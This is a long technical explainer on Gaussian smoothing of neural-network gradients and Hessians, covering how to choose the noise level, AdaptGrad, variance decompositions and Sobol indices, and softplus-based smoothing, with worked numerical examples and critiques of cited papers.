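With many features, almost all isotropic noise vectors have nearly the same length. The squared length has mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d), so its relative spread shrinks as d grows. The noisy inputs therefore lie close to a sphere of radius σ√d around x. For a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 pixels, the distance between x and the noisy inputs typically varies by about 2.5%.

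When the input dimension d is large, most of the Gaussian's total weight lies at distances close to σ√d from x, even though the weight of a single point is highest at x. A point at distance σ√d has exp(−d/2) times the weight of x, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ times for 784 pixels. But the volume at distance R from x grows like Rᵈ⁻¹, and that growth outweighs the falling weight until R is close to σ√d.

Torop and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing σ. To study how f behaves at distance r from x, set

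σ = r/√d.

The paper gives the covariance as (r/√d)I, but its experiments use r/√d as the standard deviation, which is the correct reading. For 784 pixels and r = 0.25, σ = 0.25/28 ≈ 0.0089, so σ² ≈ 8.0 × 10⁻⁵.

They then compared three values of σ on held-out images: r/√d, three quarters of it and half of it. They kept the one whose gradient and Hessian best predicted f over a ball of radius r. For r = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this was σ = 3r/(4√d), or σ² = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The three-quarters value was best in all 18 combinations of dataset, network output and radius.

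A calculation for one neuron gives a possible reason. Suppose x lies on the kink of a neuron whose weight vector has length 1, and let u be the distance moved across the kink. For random points in the ball, u is roughly normal with standard deviation s = r/√d. The neuron's output is u/2 + |u|/2. The quadratic model, which Torop and colleagues start from f(x) instead of h(x), predicts u/2 + Hu²/2, where H = 0.399/σ is the smoothed second derivative. The mean-squared error is smallest when

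H = E|u|³/E[u⁴] = 0.532/s,

which requires σ = 0.75s. Real networks have many kinks, most of which miss x, so this is at best part of the explanation.

The rule suits questions about average behaviour in random directions. It works less well for a single direction, because a noise vector of length r spreads over all d features and moves only about r/√d along any given line. An adversarial attack, which changes the input slightly to make the network misclassify it, depends on a few particular directions, so for attacks Torop and colleagues instead chose σ by its success on held-out images. In all 15 combinations of dataset and attack size r, the σ they selected for SmoothHess lay between r/√d and r. For attacks of size 0.25 on MNIST, it was 0.032, which puts the noisy images about 0.89 from the original.

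SmoothGrad's usual noise produces copies much further from the original input. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, the noisy copies lie about 39 units from the original, roughly a tenth of the 388 units between an all-black image and an all-white one. On a 28 × 28 image, the same σ gives a distance of 2.8, about 11 times the radius of 0.25 in the example above. A SmoothGrad map with the usual settings and a SmoothHess matrix with σ = r/√d can therefore describe quite different neighbourhoods. They form a consistent quadratic model only if both use the same Σ.

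### The frequency view

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the effect of σ in terms of frequency. They treat f as a sum of waves over the input space, some slow and some fast. Smoothing shrinks a ripple sin(kx) by the factor exp(−k²σ²/2) derived earlier, while differentiation multiplies its height by k, which amplifies fast ripples. The smoothed gradient does both, so its response to a ripple is

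k exp(−k²σ²/2).

The smoothed gradient's response to a ripple of frequency k is k exp(−k²σ²/2). This response peaks at k = 1/σ and is small for much slower or faster ripples, so the operation is a band-pass filter. The Hessian adds a second differentiation, so its response is k² exp(−k²σ²/2), which peaks at k = √2/σ. The table gives both responses as fractions of their peaks.

| kσ | Gradient of h | Hessian of h |
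|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

For the same noise, the gradient responds most to ripples with a wavelength of about 6.3σ and the Hessian to ripples of about 4.4σ, so the Hessian emphasises somewhat finer variation.

With several features and a general covariance Σ, smoothing multiplies the ripple sin(k·x) by exp(−½kᵀΣk). If Σ = diag(0.04, 0.01), a ripple of frequency 10 keeps 14% of its height if it varies along the first axis and 61% if along the second. A larger variance in one direction gives distant inputs in that direction more influence and removes more of the fine variation along it.

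Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as the input moves, not how fine the patterns in a picture are. Mehrpanah and colleagues observed, though, that fine detail in a picture tends to be high-frequency for the network in this sense too. Each σ selects its own band of frequencies, so maps made with different σ can give contradictory results about which pixels matter.

They also apply the band-pass argument to averages of squared gradients, a SmoothGrad variant that they prefer to the plain average. Their formula for this case does not hold in general. For f = sin(kx), the average squared slope is

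(k²/2)(1 + exp(−2k²σ²) cos 2kx).

As σ grows, the average squared slope approaches k²/2, but the formula predicts that it falls to zero. The slopes of fast ripples alternate in sign, so they cancel in a signed average, but they don't cancel once they are squared.

The error also weakens their rule for choosing σ, which is meant to pick the noise level whose band overlaps most with the frequencies present in f. The rule maximises σ^(5/2) times the average squared gradient. For the sine wave this product grows without limit, so there is no best σ. On ImageNet, they tested the rule by deleting the pixels that a map ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. Lower scores are better on this test, and the rule scored 0.187, compared with 0.157 for the usual 10% noise.

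### Choosing the directions by hand

A user can also construct Σ from the factorisation Σ = QΛQᵀ by putting a full set of perpendicular directions in Q and the desired variances in Λ, then multiplying. Torop and colleagues describe this method and another for users who care about only a few directions. In the second case, the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which builds perpendicular vectors one at a time, supplies the remaining directions, and the user can give these a variance close to zero. Torop and colleagues write the entries of Λ as σ₁, …, σ_d, but these are variances, so a direction that needs a standard deviation of 0.1 gets an entry of 0.01.

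For example, moving a recording along one direction might raise every reading in the first half-second together. Smoothing with a large variance along that direction would show how the network responds when the whole interval shifts, rather than when each reading changes independently.

We can sample the noise by drawing a standard normal vector ε and setting δ = QΛ^(1/2)ε. Inverting a general covariance matrix takes computation proportional to d³, but here the factors Q and Λ give the inverse directly as QΛ⁻¹Qᵀ.

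If aᵢ is a unit eigenvector of the covariance and λᵢ is its eigenvalue, the sampling noise in the Hessian estimate along aᵢ is proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so directions with almost no smoothing produce the noisiest entries. Adding noise only along the k directions of interest, and estimating only the k × k table of interactions among them, usually avoids this problem. For directions i and j, the estimate is the average of (aᵢ·δ)(aⱼ·∇f(x + δ))/λᵢ over noise samples δ.

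Torop and colleagues used only isotropic covariances in their experiments. Their results support Gaussian smoothing with a well-chosen σ, but don't show whether smoothing more in some directions than in others would improve it.

### AdaptGrad

Noise of a fixed size pushes some pixels outside their valid range. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 ImageNet images, with 50 noisy copies of each and σ at 20% of the pixel range. About 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image had some that did.

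Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level according to its distance from the nearer limit of the range. The covariance is diagonal, with standard deviations

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ)/(√2 erfinv((1 + c)/2)).

Here x_min and x_max are the limits, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level, for which they recommend 0.95. With this c, the denominator is 2.24. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 gets noise with standard deviation 0.223, a pixel of 0.9 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets none. At most 2.5% of a pixel's draws leave the range, so the formula is stricter than the stated confidence level, which would allow 5%.

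Zhou and colleagues compared the maps mainly by sparseness, which is higher when a map concentrates its values on fewer pixels. On VGG16, an image classifier, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, the raw gradient 0.542 and SmoothGrad 0.533. The order was the same on two other classifiers, InceptionV3 and ResNet50. They also found AdaptGrad's maps visibly clearer and more detailed. Combining AdaptGrad with other gradient methods usually improved those methods' scores.

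Sparseness measures how concentrated a map looks, but a concentrated map can still misrepresent the network. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such scores evaluate explanations only indirectly. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad's noise level also averages about 11% of the range, compared with 20% for SmoothGrad, so part of the gain may come from using less noise rather than from adapting the noise to each pixel value. Running SmoothGrad at about 11% would help to separate the two effects.

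Because the noise level depends on x, each input has its own Σ. The average gradient at x is still the gradient of a smoothed function, the one that uses x's covariance everywhere, but AdaptGrad maps of two different images generally come from different smoothed functions. AdaptGrad's covariance also suits gradients better than Hessians. SmoothHess needs noise in at least one of two features to measure their interaction, so with AdaptGrad's covariance it can't measure the interaction between two pure black pixels, which get no noise. In MNIST, this would affect most pairs of background pixels.

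A simpler remedy is to keep all noisy images between 0 and 1, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) does in its description of SmoothGrad. The obvious way is clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. For a black pixel, clipping sets half of the draws to zero and raises the average value by 0.4σ. The noisy inputs are then no longer Gaussian or centred on x, so the average gradient isn't the gradient of h and Stein's lemma doesn't apply.

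Noise with a triangular density, which is zero beyond a fixed distance, would avoid clipping if the triangle were scaled to keep every draw in range for each pixel. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024) proved in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* that smoothing with this noise still produces a differentiable function. However, their formula multiplies each output by a weight that grows without limit as the draw approaches the edge of the triangle, so a few samples can dominate the estimate and increase its sampling error.

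### Fitting the covariance to data

A covariance fitted to data would make the noise resemble the variation among real inputs. The simplest choice is Σ = τ²C, where C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and τ sets the size of the noise. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so the noise would consist of smooth patches instead of independent specks. A step would have more weight the more often real images differ in that way.

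Pixels that never vary, such as the corners of most handwritten digits, make C impossible to invert, so one must add a small amount of isotropic noise or work only in the directions where the data vary. C also describes the whole dataset with a single matrix, although cats and cars vary in different ways. One could compute C from only the training examples nearest to x, but with 784 features an invertible matrix requires at least 785 examples, and the nearest 785 images may not be very similar to x.

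Another approach is to learn Σ. Petersen and colleagues write Σ = LLᵀ and give a formula for the derivative of the smoothed output with respect to L, so gradient descent can adjust a full covariance matrix. Their applications include sorting, shortest paths and rendering. Using this method to explain a network would require an objective, such as predicting f accurately over a set of realistic inputs. Someone still has to choose those inputs, and the learned neighbourhood depends on that choice.

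Neither the SmoothHess nor the AdaptGrad experiments fitted a full covariance to data.

### The objection from unrealistic inputs

An image can have valid pixel values and still look unlike anything in the training data. Independent noise produces static, which is rare in photographs. Training does little to control a network's outputs on such images, so critics can argue that h mixes the network's behaviour on real images with behaviour that never matters in use. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their own framework that independent Gaussian noise does not depend on where realistic inputs lie.

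There is evidence that the problem occurs at the usual noise levels. *NoiseGrad* (2021), which introduced a method that perturbs a network's weights instead of its inputs, reports that SmoothGrad's recommended noise of 10% to 20% pushes inputs across the decision boundary and significantly reduces accuracy. The paper suggests that SmoothGrad's maps therefore partly reflect gradients near the boundary, where the output changes most steeply. For example, the slope of a class probability p with respect to the class score is p(1 − p). If the network is almost certain about the original image, that slope is close to zero, and noisy copies near the boundary can dominate the average.

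Torop and colleagues encountered a similar problem in a much smaller setting. They trained a network on a function of two features, each between −2 and 2, and estimated the Hessian at the centre. They noted that by the time σ² reached 1, the estimate included samples from outside the training region. At that variance, about 9% of the noisy inputs lie outside it.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. Unrealistic inputs are relevant when the goal is to learn how a classifier will respond to sensor noise or to an attacker. Randomized smoothing, for instance, deliberately classifies noisy copies of an image. The objection is more serious when a map is supposed to explain why the network classified an ordinary photograph as it did, since the explanation may then depend on images the network would never receive.

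Reducing σ to 0.0089 helps, because a noisy digit then looks the same as the original and the network's behaviour on it is likely to be relevant. However, a smaller σ also gives less smoothing and more sampling error in the Hessian. Training the network on noisy images also helps, since the noisy inputs then resemble its training data, but this changes the network under study.

A covariance fitted to data addresses the objection more directly, but only for moderate steps from x. Realistic images probably form a curved set, while the Gaussian spreads from x in straight lines, so a large enough step leaves the set even if it starts in a realistic direction.

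A useful check is to record how often the noise changes the predicted class. This takes almost no extra computation, because computing each gradient already requires running the network on the noisy input. If the class rarely changes, the average mostly describes inputs that the network classifies the same way, but if it changes often, the smoothed derivatives combine the network's behaviour on both sides of a decision boundary.

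## How smoothed derivatives divide up the output's variation

The covariance Σ can also describe how the inputs vary in practice, for example because of sensor noise or differences between patients. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much of the output's variance comes from each input and from each pair of inputs. The gradient and Hessian of h provide part of this breakdown, because each accounts for a separate share of the variance.

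### The variance expansion

Let g be the gradient of h at x and H its Hessian, both of which one can estimate from the network's gradients. For noise δ drawn from N(0, Σ),

Var f(x + δ) = gᵀΣg + ½ tr(HΣHΣ) + higher-order terms,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the variance of the best linear fit to f over the cloud, and the second is the extra variance that a quadratic fit captures. The remaining terms come from third and later derivatives of h, and none of them is negative.

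To see why the terms add without overlap, split the output into four parts:

f(x + δ) = h(x) + g·δ + ½(δᵀHδ − tr(HΣ)) + r(δ).

Here r is the remainder left over from the quadratic fit. The variances of the parts add up to the output's variance if the parts are uncorrelated. The linear and quadratic parts are uncorrelated because their product contains only odd powers of the noise, which average to zero. The remainder is uncorrelated with the linear part because g is the slope of the best linear fit.

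For the quadratic part, the formula for the Hessian that uses only outputs gives

E[(δδᵀ − Σ) f(x + δ)] = ΣHΣ.

Replacing f with the quadratic part gives the same matrix, so the remainder contributes nothing to this average and is uncorrelated with every product δᵢδⱼ. The variance of δᵀHδ is 2 tr(HΣHΣ), so the variance of ½δᵀHδ is ½ tr(HΣHΣ).

The higher orders work the same way. With one input and Z = δ/σ, the successive parts are multiples of the Hermite polynomials Z, Z² − 1, Z³ − 3Z and so on. *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference* (2023) sets out the two properties that the expansion needs. Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated under a Gaussian, and together they can represent any function with a finite mean square. The variance is

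σ²(h′)² + σ⁴(h″)²/2 + σ⁶(h‴)²/6 + …,

with k! in the denominator of the kth term. Only derivatives of h appear, so the expansion holds for ReLU networks.

If the noise is independent across features, with variance σᵢ² in feature i, the first two orders split into

- σᵢ²gᵢ² for the linear effect of feature i,
- ½σᵢ⁴Hᵢᵢ² for its own curvature, and
- σᵢ²σⱼ²Hᵢⱼ² for the interaction between features i and j.

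Each of these is an amount of output variance, so the terms are comparable even when the features have different units.

### A worked example

For f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) at the origin with Σ = I, the sum δ₁ + δ₂ has variance 2. The mean of f is √2 × 0.399 = 0.564, and its mean square is 1, half the mean square of the sum. The variance of f is therefore 1 − 0.564² = 0.682.

The formula for a smoothed neuron gives ½ for both entries of g and 0.399/√2 = 0.282 for all four entries of H. The variance then splits as follows.

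| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ½² + ½² | 0.500 | 73.3% |
| Single-input curvature | ½(0.282² + 0.282²) | 0.080 | 11.7% |
| Interaction | 0.282² | 0.080 | 11.7% |
| Higher order | remainder | 0.023 | 3.3% |

The third-order term is zero at the kink, and the fourth-order term supplies 0.013 of the 0.023.

For a real network, one can estimate the total variance from the outputs on the noisy inputs, then subtract the linear and quadratic terms to get the higher-order share. But squaring a noisy estimate of H inflates the quadratic term. If f is linear, its true Hessian is zero, but with n independent samples of isotropic noise, the estimated quadratic term averages (d + 1)/(4n) times the linear one. With 784 features and 1,000 samples, this is about 20%. Pairing each noise sample with its negative removes the error for a linear f. For other functions, one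 can estimate the Hessian twice from separate samples and use ½ tr(Ĥ₁ΣĤ₂Σ), which is correct on average.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the output's variance among individual inputs and combinations of inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss, 2019) defines them for independent inputs by writing f as a constant, plus a function of each input, plus a function of each pair, and so on up to all d inputs. Each function must average to zero over any one of its inputs. This condition makes the decomposition unique and the functions uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

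The Sobol index of an input or group is the variance of its function divided by the total variance. An input's total index also includes every interaction involving that input.

In the example, fixing δ₁ and averaging over δ₂ gives the smoothed ReLU δ₁Φ(δ₁) + φ(δ₁). Its variance is 0.291, so each input has an index of 42.6%. The interaction accounts for the remaining 14.7%, and each input's total index is 57.4%.

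The smoothed Hessian gave 11.7% for the interaction. The other 3.0 percentage points come from higher-order terms that involve both inputs. For some functions the gap is much larger, and a mixed derivative in the smoothed Hessian can be zero even when the two inputs interact within the cloud. For example, if f = x₁²x₂ and Σ = I, the smoothed function is h = (x₁² + 1)x₂, and its mixed derivative 2x₁ is zero at the origin. Writing f as x₂ + (x₁² − 1)x₂ splits it into a main effect with variance 1 and an interaction with variance 2, so the interaction has a Sobol index of 67%.

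Derivatives of h still give a guaranteed minimum. Roustant and colleagues prove that, for independent normal inputs, the variance that involves input 1 is at least

σ₁²g₁² + σ₁²(σ₂²H₁₂² + … + σ_d²H₁d²).

This lower bound keeps some of the Hermite terms and drops the rest, which cannot be negative. In the example, it gives a total index of at least 48.3%. Adding the term for the input's own curvature, ½σ₁⁴H₁₁², raises the bound to 54.2%, close to the true value of 57.4%.

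### Averages of squared derivatives

Sobol indices can take many runs of a model to estimate, so engineers often use derivative-based measures instead. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey the two main ones for random inputs:

wᵢ = E[∂f/∂xᵢ] and νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²].

With Gaussian noise around x, the mean derivative wᵢ is an entry of the SmoothGrad map. Positive and negative derivatives cancel in wᵢ but not in the mean squared derivative νᵢ, which equals wᵢ² plus the variance of the derivative over the noisy inputs.

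The Gaussian Poincaré inequality links squared derivatives to the output's variance. Combined with the first term of the expansion, it gives

gᵀΣg ≤ Var f(x + δ) ≤ E[∇fᵀΣ∇f],

where ∇f is the gradient at the noisy input. *Stein-type covariance identities* (2018) credits the one-input version of both bounds to Chernoff. The lower bound averages the gradient before squaring, while the upper bound squares it before averaging.

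The expansion shows how loose the upper bound is. Applying it to each partial derivative of f shows that E[∇fᵀΣ∇f] equals the linear term plus twice the quadratic term, three times the third-order term and so on. The upper bound therefore equals the variance only when f is linear. Because it multiplies every nonlinear term by at least two, the variance cannot exceed the midpoint of the lower and upper bounds. In the example, the bounds are 0.5 and 1, their midpoint is 0.75, and the variance is 0.682.

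When the inputs are independent and normal, a similar inequality limits each input's total Sobol index to at most σᵢ²νᵢ/Var f. In the example, this bound is 73.3%, and the true index is 57.4%. The bound is most useful for showing that an input doesn't matter, because a small νᵢ guarantees a small total index. The index can still be small when νᵢ is large, so a large νᵢ doesn't show that an input matters.

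Kucherenko and Iooss illustrate this with a standard test function of eight uniformly distributed inputs, which has kinks like those of a ReLU network. With the constant appropriate to uniform inputs, the bound on the most important input's index was 3.83, although its true index was 0.788 and no index can exceed 1. The bounds still ranked the inputs correctly, but Kucherenko and Iooss warn that rankings by bound and by index can differ a lot for highly nonlinear functions. The advantage of the bounds is that their derivatives take little computation. Algorithmic differentiation, of which backpropagation is one form, produces all the derivatives with at most four to six times the computation needed for one run of the model, however many inputs there are.

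### Active subspaces

The active subspace method looks for combinations of inputs that matter. It uses the matrix

C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the active directions. Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that f doesn't change in that direction. The diagonal entries of C are the derivative-based measures νᵢ. Since C averages products of derivatives, slopes of opposite sign don't cancel, and it can reveal directions that the average gradient misses.

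In the example, the gradient is (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise, so every entry of C is ½. C has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). In terms of the single variable v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the function is √2 max(0, v), which has no interactions. The 14.7% interaction therefore depends on describing the input by x₁ and x₂. Pixels are a somewhat arbitrary way to describe an image, so a few active directions can be more informative than a long list of pairwise interactions between pixels.

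### Friedman and Popescu's interaction measure

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say that two numeric features interact if

E[(∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ)²] > 0,

where the average runs over the data. For categorical features, they replace the derivative with differences between outputs. Unlike the interaction term in the variance expansion, this measure squares the derivative before averaging, so positive and negative interactions don't cancel. For f = x₁²x₂ with standard normal data, it equals 4, although the average mixed derivative is zero.

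For continuous data, the measure is zero on a ReLU network because the Hessian is zero almost everywhere. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂) therefore has no interaction under this definition, even though the Sobol index is 14.7%.

This does not contradict the theorem reported by Kucherenko and Iooss, which states that for independent normal inputs, the interaction variance of a pair is at most σᵢ²σⱼ² times the average squared mixed derivative. That bound would be zero here, but the theorem assumes that f has square-integrable second derivatives. The second derivative of a ReLU is an infinitely narrow spike at the kink, and its square has no finite integral.

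Smoothing f first gives a positive value, but one that depends heavily on the amount of smoothing. Suppose the data are standard normal and we smooth max(0, x₁ + x₂) with isotropic noise of standard deviation τ. Averaging over the data gives

E[(∂²h/∂x₁∂x₂)²] = 1/(4πτ√(τ² + 2)).

The table compares this with the average absolute value.

| τ | Average square | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|
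| 1 | 0.046 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.561 | 0.281 |
| 0.01 | 5.63 | 0.282 |

As τ shrinks, the average square grows without limit, even though it is zero for the unsmoothed network. This happens because the squared derivative near the kink grows faster than the band where the derivative is large narrows. Squared interactions can therefore be compared across features or networks only at the same noise level. The average absolute value, however, approaches 0.282.

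In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) compute a feature's interaction score by averaging the absolute value of its mixed derivative with each other feature over the data, then summing these averages. They replace the network's ReLUs with smooth units to obtain the derivatives, and suggest SmoothHess as a possible alternative.

Friedman and Popescu also proposed a statistic that uses only outputs. It compares the average output as a function of both features with the sum of the averages for each feature alone. For independent inputs, it equals

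Vⱼₖ/(Vⱼ + Vₖ + Vⱼₖ),

where Vⱼ and Vₖ are the variances of the two single-feature parts and Vⱼₖ that of the interaction. In the example this is 14.7%, with no smoothing needed. They caution that the statistic is relative to the pair's own variance, so it can be high for two features that barely affect the output.

### Local and global analysis

A local analysis uses a small cloud around one input, and its results depend on where that input lies. The table shows how the shares for max(0, x₁ + x₂) change with the distance from the kink, measured in standard deviations of δ₁ + δ₂. A negative distance means the unit is off at the centre of the cloud. When the two features have equal, independent noise, the interaction makes up half the quadratic share.

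| Distance from kink | Variance with Σ = I | Linear | Quadratic | Higher order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.011 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| −1 | 0.137 | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.682 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.502 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.920 | 99% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Two standard deviations into the flat side, the gradient and Hessian together explain only about a third of the variance, but the variance there is very small. On the sloping side, the function is almost linear. The shares depend only on the input's distance from the kink divided by σ, so shrinking σ moves a fixed input away from the kink to a more extreme row.

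For a global analysis, which covers the whole range of inputs, one can centre the cloud on the data's mean and set Σ to the data's covariance. If the data are Gaussian, g and H describe the average behaviour of f over the dataset. However, such a wide cloud may cover many kinks, so the higher-order terms are likely to matter more.

Averaging many local analyses gives a different result. If X is a random data point and δ is small added noise,

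Var f(X + δ) = E[Var(f(X + δ) | X)] + Var h(X).

The first term is the average local variance, and the second comes from differences between data points. For max(0, x₁ + x₂) with standard normal data and noise of standard deviation 0.1, local variance makes up only 1.4% of the total. Small-noise explanations can therefore be accurate at every data point and still leave out most of the variation in outputs across the dataset.

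### Correlated inputs

The variance expansion holds for any covariance Σ, but when features are correlated, each term can't be divided cleanly among them. *Wiener-Hermite Polynomial Expansion for Multivariate Gaussian Probability Measures* (Rahman, 2017) shows that Hermite polynomials of different degrees remain uncorrelated when the inputs are dependent, but polynomials of the same degree may be correlated. The linear and quadratic totals therefore stay separate, but each includes terms shared by several features.

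For two features, the linear term is

gᵀΣg = σ₁²g₁² + σ₂²g₂² + 2Σ₁₂g₁g₂.

If the features in the example have variance 1 and correlation −0.5, the total variance falls to 0.341 and the linear term to 0.25. The features' own terms, σ₁²g₁² and σ₂²g₂², are still 0.25 each, which is 73% of the total variance, and the shared term is −73% of it. There is no obviously right way to divide the shared term between the features.

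*Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) notes that the derivative-based bound on each input's total index relies on a variance decomposition for independent inputs, so this bound also fails when the inputs are correlated. The Poincaré bound on the total variance still holds for correlated Gaussian inputs.

Conditional averages can also attribute variance to a feature that the function doesn't use. If f = x₂ and the two features are standard normal with correlation 0.5, then E[f | x₁] = 0.5x₁, which accounts for 25% of the variance even though f doesn't depend on x₁. The gradient entry g₁ is correctly zero. The conditional average is more useful for predicting the output from x₁, and the gradient is more useful for finding out what the network computes with x₁.

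A linear change of variables can make the inputs independent, which gives valid Sobol indices, but for combinations of features. Many such changes of variables exist, and the indices can depend on which one is used. Rotating independent standard normal features keeps them independent, but in the active subspace example a rotation removed the interaction entirely.

Correlation in the training data can also affect what the network learns. Friedman and Popescu point out that if two features are nearly collinear, a model can represent a nonlinear effect of one as an interaction between the two, with little loss of accuracy. A method can then correctly measure an interaction in the network that is absent from the process that generated the data.

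### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The variance formula can fail for non-Gaussian inputs, even when the function is simple. For f = x² and a mean-zero input with variance σ², the formula gives 2σ⁴. This is correct for a normal input, but the actual variance for a uniform input is 0.8σ⁴. If the input is skewed, x and x² are also correlated, so the linear and quadratic parts no longer contribute separately to the variance.

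Other distributions need other functions in place of Hermite polynomials. For uniform inputs, Roustant and colleagues use cosine waves, and the resulting lower bounds weight the derivatives differently at different points. Their main method has no equivalent set of functions for the Laplace distribution, so they derive its bounds with a different method.

The upper bound also holds for many other distributions, with a larger constant. Kucherenko and Iooss list the best constants for several of them. In units of the input's variance, the constant is 1 for a normal input, 1.22 for a uniform one and 4 for an exponential one. At equal variance, the same squared derivatives therefore give a bound four times as high for an exponential input as for a normal one.

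If the inputs are independent and continuous, there is also an exact solution. Each input can be written as xᵢ = Tᵢ(zᵢ), where zᵢ is standard normal and Tᵢ is an increasing function chosen to give xᵢ the right distribution. The variance expansion then applies to the network as a function of z. Because each Tᵢ involves only one input, the Sobol indices are the same as for the original features. But the derivatives change, and any curvature in Tᵢ adds to the curvature of the network.

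## Smoothing the internal units instead

Unit smoothing replaces every ReLU in a trained network with a smooth curve and keeps the weights and biases. If the ReLUs are the network's only source of kinks, the new network, f_β, has derivatives of every order. Backpropagation computes these derivatives directly, without drawing random noise, so they have no sampling error.

### Softplus

The usual replacement is softplus,

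softplus_β(u) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βu)).

It lies above ReLU everywhere, and the gap is widest at the kink, where it is log(2)/β, or about 0.69/β. A larger β therefore brings the curve closer to ReLU. The first two derivatives are

1/(1 + exp(−βu)) and β exp(−βu)/(1 + exp(−βu))².

The slope rises from 0 to 1, like that of a Gaussian-smoothed ReLU. The second derivative is largest at u = 0, where it equals β/4.

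Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used softplus to build an attack. They altered images so that a classifier's output stayed nearly constant while its explanation changed. Gradient descent on an explanation requires useful second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks, so they replaced ReLU with softplus. Wang and colleagues describe this replacement as a common technique in such attacks. Dombrowski and colleagues then proposed using softplus to compute more stable explanations. Their method, β-smoothing, keeps the ReLU network for predictions and takes the explanation from its softplus copy. They found that a β of around 1 works well in practice.

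### How β limits the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with a smooth activation a is a sum over its hidden units:

∇²f_β(x) = Σₖ (∂f_β/∂gₖ) a″(uₖ) ∇uₖ∇uₖᵀ,

where uₖ is the input to unit k and gₖ is its output. In a ReLU network a″ is zero away from the kinks, so every term vanishes. With softplus, a″ is a bump of height β/4, and a unit contributes noticeably only when uₖ is within a few multiples of 1/β of zero.

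Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound for fully connected networks. With L layers, weight matrices W⁽ˡ⁾ and softplus activations, it reads

‖∇²f_β‖ ≤ (β/4) Σₘ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖² ⋯ ‖W⁽ᵐ⁾‖² ‖W⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖,

where m runs from 1 to L. The norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Term m covers the curvature that arises in layer m. The norms up to that layer appear squared because ∇uₖ occurs twice in each unit's contribution.

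The bound is proportional to β and grows quickly with depth. At β = 10, one layer with weight norm 2 has a bound of 10, while five such layers have a bound of 4,960. The corresponding limit for function smoothing, 0.80/σ times the Lipschitz constant, depends on depth only through that constant. For the five layers, the constant is at most 2⁵ = 32, so with σ = 0.18 the Hessian can stretch a unit vector by at most about 142. The Frobenius norm is at least as large as this maximum stretch, so the bound of 4,960 also limits the stretch. Both figures are worst cases, and a real network's Hessian may be far smaller.

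### Softplus as an average over logistic noise

Softplus is also an average of ReLU over noise, but the noise is logistic instead of Gaussian. Let ε have the logistic distribution with

P(ε ≤ t) = 1/(1 + exp(−βt)),

and consider the average E[max(0, u + ε)]. Its slope is the probability that the noisy unit is on, P(ε > −u). The distribution is symmetric, so this probability is 1/(1 + exp(−βu)), which is the slope of softplus. The average and softplus both approach zero as u falls to minus infinity, so they are the same function.

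The second derivative of softplus is therefore the logistic density. Its standard deviation is π/(√3β), or about 1.81/β. The table compares softplus at β = 1.81 with a Gaussian-smoothed ReLU, so that the noise has standard deviation 1 in both cases.

| u | Softplus value | Gaussian value | Softplus second derivative | Gaussian second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.399 | 0.453 | 0.399 |
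| −1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.219 | 0.242 |
| −2 | 0.0145 | 0.0085 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| −3 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 | 0.0078 | 0.0044 |

The curves are almost identical near the kink. Further away, softplus approaches ReLU more slowly because the logistic distribution has heavier tails. At u = −5, the softplus value is more than 1,000 times the Gaussian one, although both are tiny.

Dombrowski and colleagues match softplus to a Gaussian of width log(2)√(2π)/β, or about 1.74/β. They call this the variance, but it acts as a standard deviation. This width gives the two smoothed curves equal values at the kink. A width of 1.81/β would instead give the two noise distributions equal standard deviations.

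### The theorem linking softplus to SmoothGrad

The 2019 paper proves a relation between the two kinds of smoothing for a single unit, g(x) = max(0, w·x). If g_β denotes the unit after softplus has replaced ReLU, then

E[∇g(x − ε)] = ∇g_(β/‖w‖)(x),

where ε is a vector of logistic noise with parameter β and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The left-hand side is SmoothGrad with logistic noise. The right-hand side is an ordinary gradient of the softplus unit.

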